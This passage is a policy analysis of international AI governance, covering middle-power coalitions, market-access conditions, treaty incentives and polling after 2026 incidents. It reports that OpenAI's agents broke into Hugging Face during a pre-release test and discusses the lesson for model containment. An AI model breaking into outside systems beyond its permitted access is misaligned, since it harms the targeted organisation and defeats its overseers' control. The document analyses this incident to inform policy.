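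The United States is the hardest country to pressure, though it too depends on other chip-producing countries. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal in which allies supply chips and the United States gives them access to frontier AI. The allies might worry that the United States would break the deal once it had superintelligence. Forethought suggests that they could eventually demand a means of destroying American data centres if that happened, though no American government seems likely to accept this.

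The deal would also secure access to AI without making AI safer. Allies have limited leverage and may prefer to use it to help their own economies. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges AI safety advocates to focus on these countries' national interests instead of global governance.

### Access to markets and shared benefits

LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members combine their markets and require testing before release and independent audits from any AI company that wants to sell there. They want these countries to agree on a joint safety agenda as they prepare for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

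A middle power could achieve little alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who said "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause, and who concluded that Canada needed a coalition. Brookings, an American think tank, also favours joint action but thinks it should stay modest, since no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology.

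A coalition of states that made market access conditional on compliance could probably get developers to accept tests and audits, but not a capability cap. If the coalition accounted for 30 percent of a developer's revenue and compliance cost 2 percent, the developer would comply. If the coalition instead demanded that the developer stop training a model expected to double its revenue, the developer would do better to leave the market. The coalition's hospitals and banks would then lose the developer's models, so its governments might give in first. They would also have little control over free models that people download.

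Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining an agreement. They cite a 2022 study that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. Shared benefits mainly attract countries that have no frontier AI and would give up the least by signing, as aid did under the Montreal Protocol. Their membership would still be useful, because a developer couldn't escape the rules by moving there. A leading state might also agree to share its technology if that brought its companies more customers.

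### Did the 2026 incidents change minds?

Many people who want stricter rules expect governments to act only after something goes wrong. Scholefield and colleagues recommend incident reporting partly because the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is possible to compare what governments offered before and after an incident.

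| | Before the July break-in | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States, at home | An order on voluntary testing; temporary limits on the release of two models | An unpublished testing framework; a voluntary accord with companies |
| United States and China | Agreement to hold a dialogue on AI | An incident channel; talk of undefined "guardrails" |
| European Union | Binding duties, with enforcement powers due in August | Requests for information under those powers |

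The biggest change in American policy came before the break-in. A draft executive order from late 2025 dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", according to *What Should Be Done*. By early May 2026, the White House was considering whether to vet new models before release (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials, who learned about it without needing an accident to reveal it. Trump cancelled the resulting executive order because he thought it might be too burdensome, but signed it a few days later with one change, according to the blogger thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

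After July, the US government accepted no commitments stricter than those it already had. The incident channel with China is the step most likely to have been influenced by the break-in, because it deals with this kind of event. But the two countries had agreed in May to talk about AI, so they might have set up a channel anyway. The EU's new powers began in August because its law had fixed that date long before. The break-in affected how the EU used them, since the Commission later asked companies about recent incidents.

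Public concern changed more than policy did. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked how many Americans named AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

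Most Americans already wanted more regulation in December, and the share rose only from 60 to 66 percent by October. The issue had become more important to them, but it still ranked far below inflation, which 61 percent named.

The timing doesn't show that the break-in caused this rise. The August figure came after the break-in, but most of the increase came later. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by then AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown and data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns. The incidents may have contributed to both, but four national surveys are too few to separate these effects.

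An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults from late September found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. Slightly fewer than half wanted it to prioritize competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down. A single survey can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's opinion.

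Americans who want more AI regulation may not want a treaty. When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three groups they would trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose an international organisation. A president might therefore find it easier to defend an agreement that relied on independent testers than one run by a new UN agency.

Americans also worry more about AI hacking than about extinction. In an October survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, while 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Better security and incident reports would address the more common fear without a capability cap. There is little comparable evidence from China, and Finke notes that data on public support for limiting AI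 is sparse in most countries.

Governments can also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers is dangerous but also useful for espionage.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to respond to such threats by taking control of the technology, for example by allowing only trusted partners access and giving intelligence agencies more say. A government with that much control could more easily make its companies obey a treaty, but it would also be less willing to give foreign inspectors access to models it had come to regard as weapons.

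The details of an accident affect which rules states find more attractive afterwards. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, so a requirement to test models before release wouldn't have prevented it. The clearest lesson was that developers need to contain their models better during tests, and a process rule can require this. A cap would have prevented the break-in only if it had been low enough to stop OpenAI from building the model.
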